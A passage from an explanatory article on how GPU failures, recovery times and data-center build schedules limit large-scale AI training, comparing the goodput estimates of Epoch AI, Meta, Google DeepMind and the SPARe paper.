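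Failures would limit a job in which every chip has to work in step long before it reached the latency wall. One of Epoch AI's examples uses 300 million H100s, and at Llama 3's failure rate such a job would be interrupted every 0.6 seconds. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* describes an earlier obstacle, at about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, where moving data between chips begins to limit training. That is within a factor of two of the largest run feasible with full restarts. Much larger batches could raise the data-movement limit and would also provide enough work for more replicas.

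When goodput stays near 80 or 90%, construction schedules matter more than hardware failures. A gigawatt-scale data center takes about two years to build. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* contrasts the 122 days that xAI needed for its first Colossus cluster with more typical lead times of one to two years. One late building could delay a run by more than the one to two months lost to failures at Prometheus's goodput.

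### Where the researchers disagree

Epoch AI concludes that hardware failures won't limit AI scaling. Salpekar and colleagues at Meta call goodput at 100,000 GPUs "unacceptable" when each failure restarts the whole job. Google DeepMind's researchers expect that training will have to put availability first as it spreads over distant and less reliable clusters. In *SPARe*, Lee and colleagues believe that restarts will soon dominate training jobs.

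Applying the same formula to each team's recovery time removes much of this conflict. The table uses 600,000 GPUs with one failure every 5 minutes on average, and leaves out checkpoints, missing replicas and redundant computation.

| Assumption | Whole job stops for | Goodput |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's estimate of recovery for Llama 3 | 5 minutes | 37% |
| Meta, full restart | 10 minutes | 14% |
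| Meta, partial recovery | 3 minutes | 55% |
| Google DeepMind, elastic training | 30 seconds | 90% |
| *SPARe*, full restart | 60 minutes | Almost 0 |
| *SPARe*, regrouping after a failure it can mask | 0.1 seconds | Almost 100% |

Even with Epoch AI's recovery estimate, this job would spend little more than a third of its time training. Epoch AI's optimistic conclusion is based only on checkpoints, while *SPARe*'s pessimistic conclusion about ordinary restarts depends on an unmeasured 60-minute figure.

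The teams disagree about whether engineers can keep recovery time from growing with the cluster. Epoch AI expects "significant engineering work" but no fundamental obstacle. Salpekar and colleagues point out that recovery would have to get faster as clusters grow to make up for more frequent failures, and they have found even keeping recovery time constant hard. The *SPARe* team expects restart time to rise in proportion to the number of GPUs. Meta's measurements support the two more cautious views for full restarts. Google's experience with Gemini 2.5 supports Epoch AI's view, provided that most of the job keeps running through a failure.

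They also disagree about how closely a run must follow the sequence of updates it would have made without failures. *SPARe* preserves every full batch but needs two to three times the computation. Meta lets a batch shrink while a replica is away, but its machine-learning staff insisted that the run use each batch of data exactly once, so a returning replica resumes where it left off in the data. Google DeepMind departs furthest from the original sequence by letting the learners' weights differ. Small-scale tests favor the looser approaches, which lose far less computing. At the frontier, the choice also depends on how much risk a developer will take with a run that costs billions of dollars.

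Meta has published a plan for Prometheus to have about a million GPUs "all functioning in lockstep". If that means one synchronous job, it is the kind of run that Google DeepMind's researchers want to replace.
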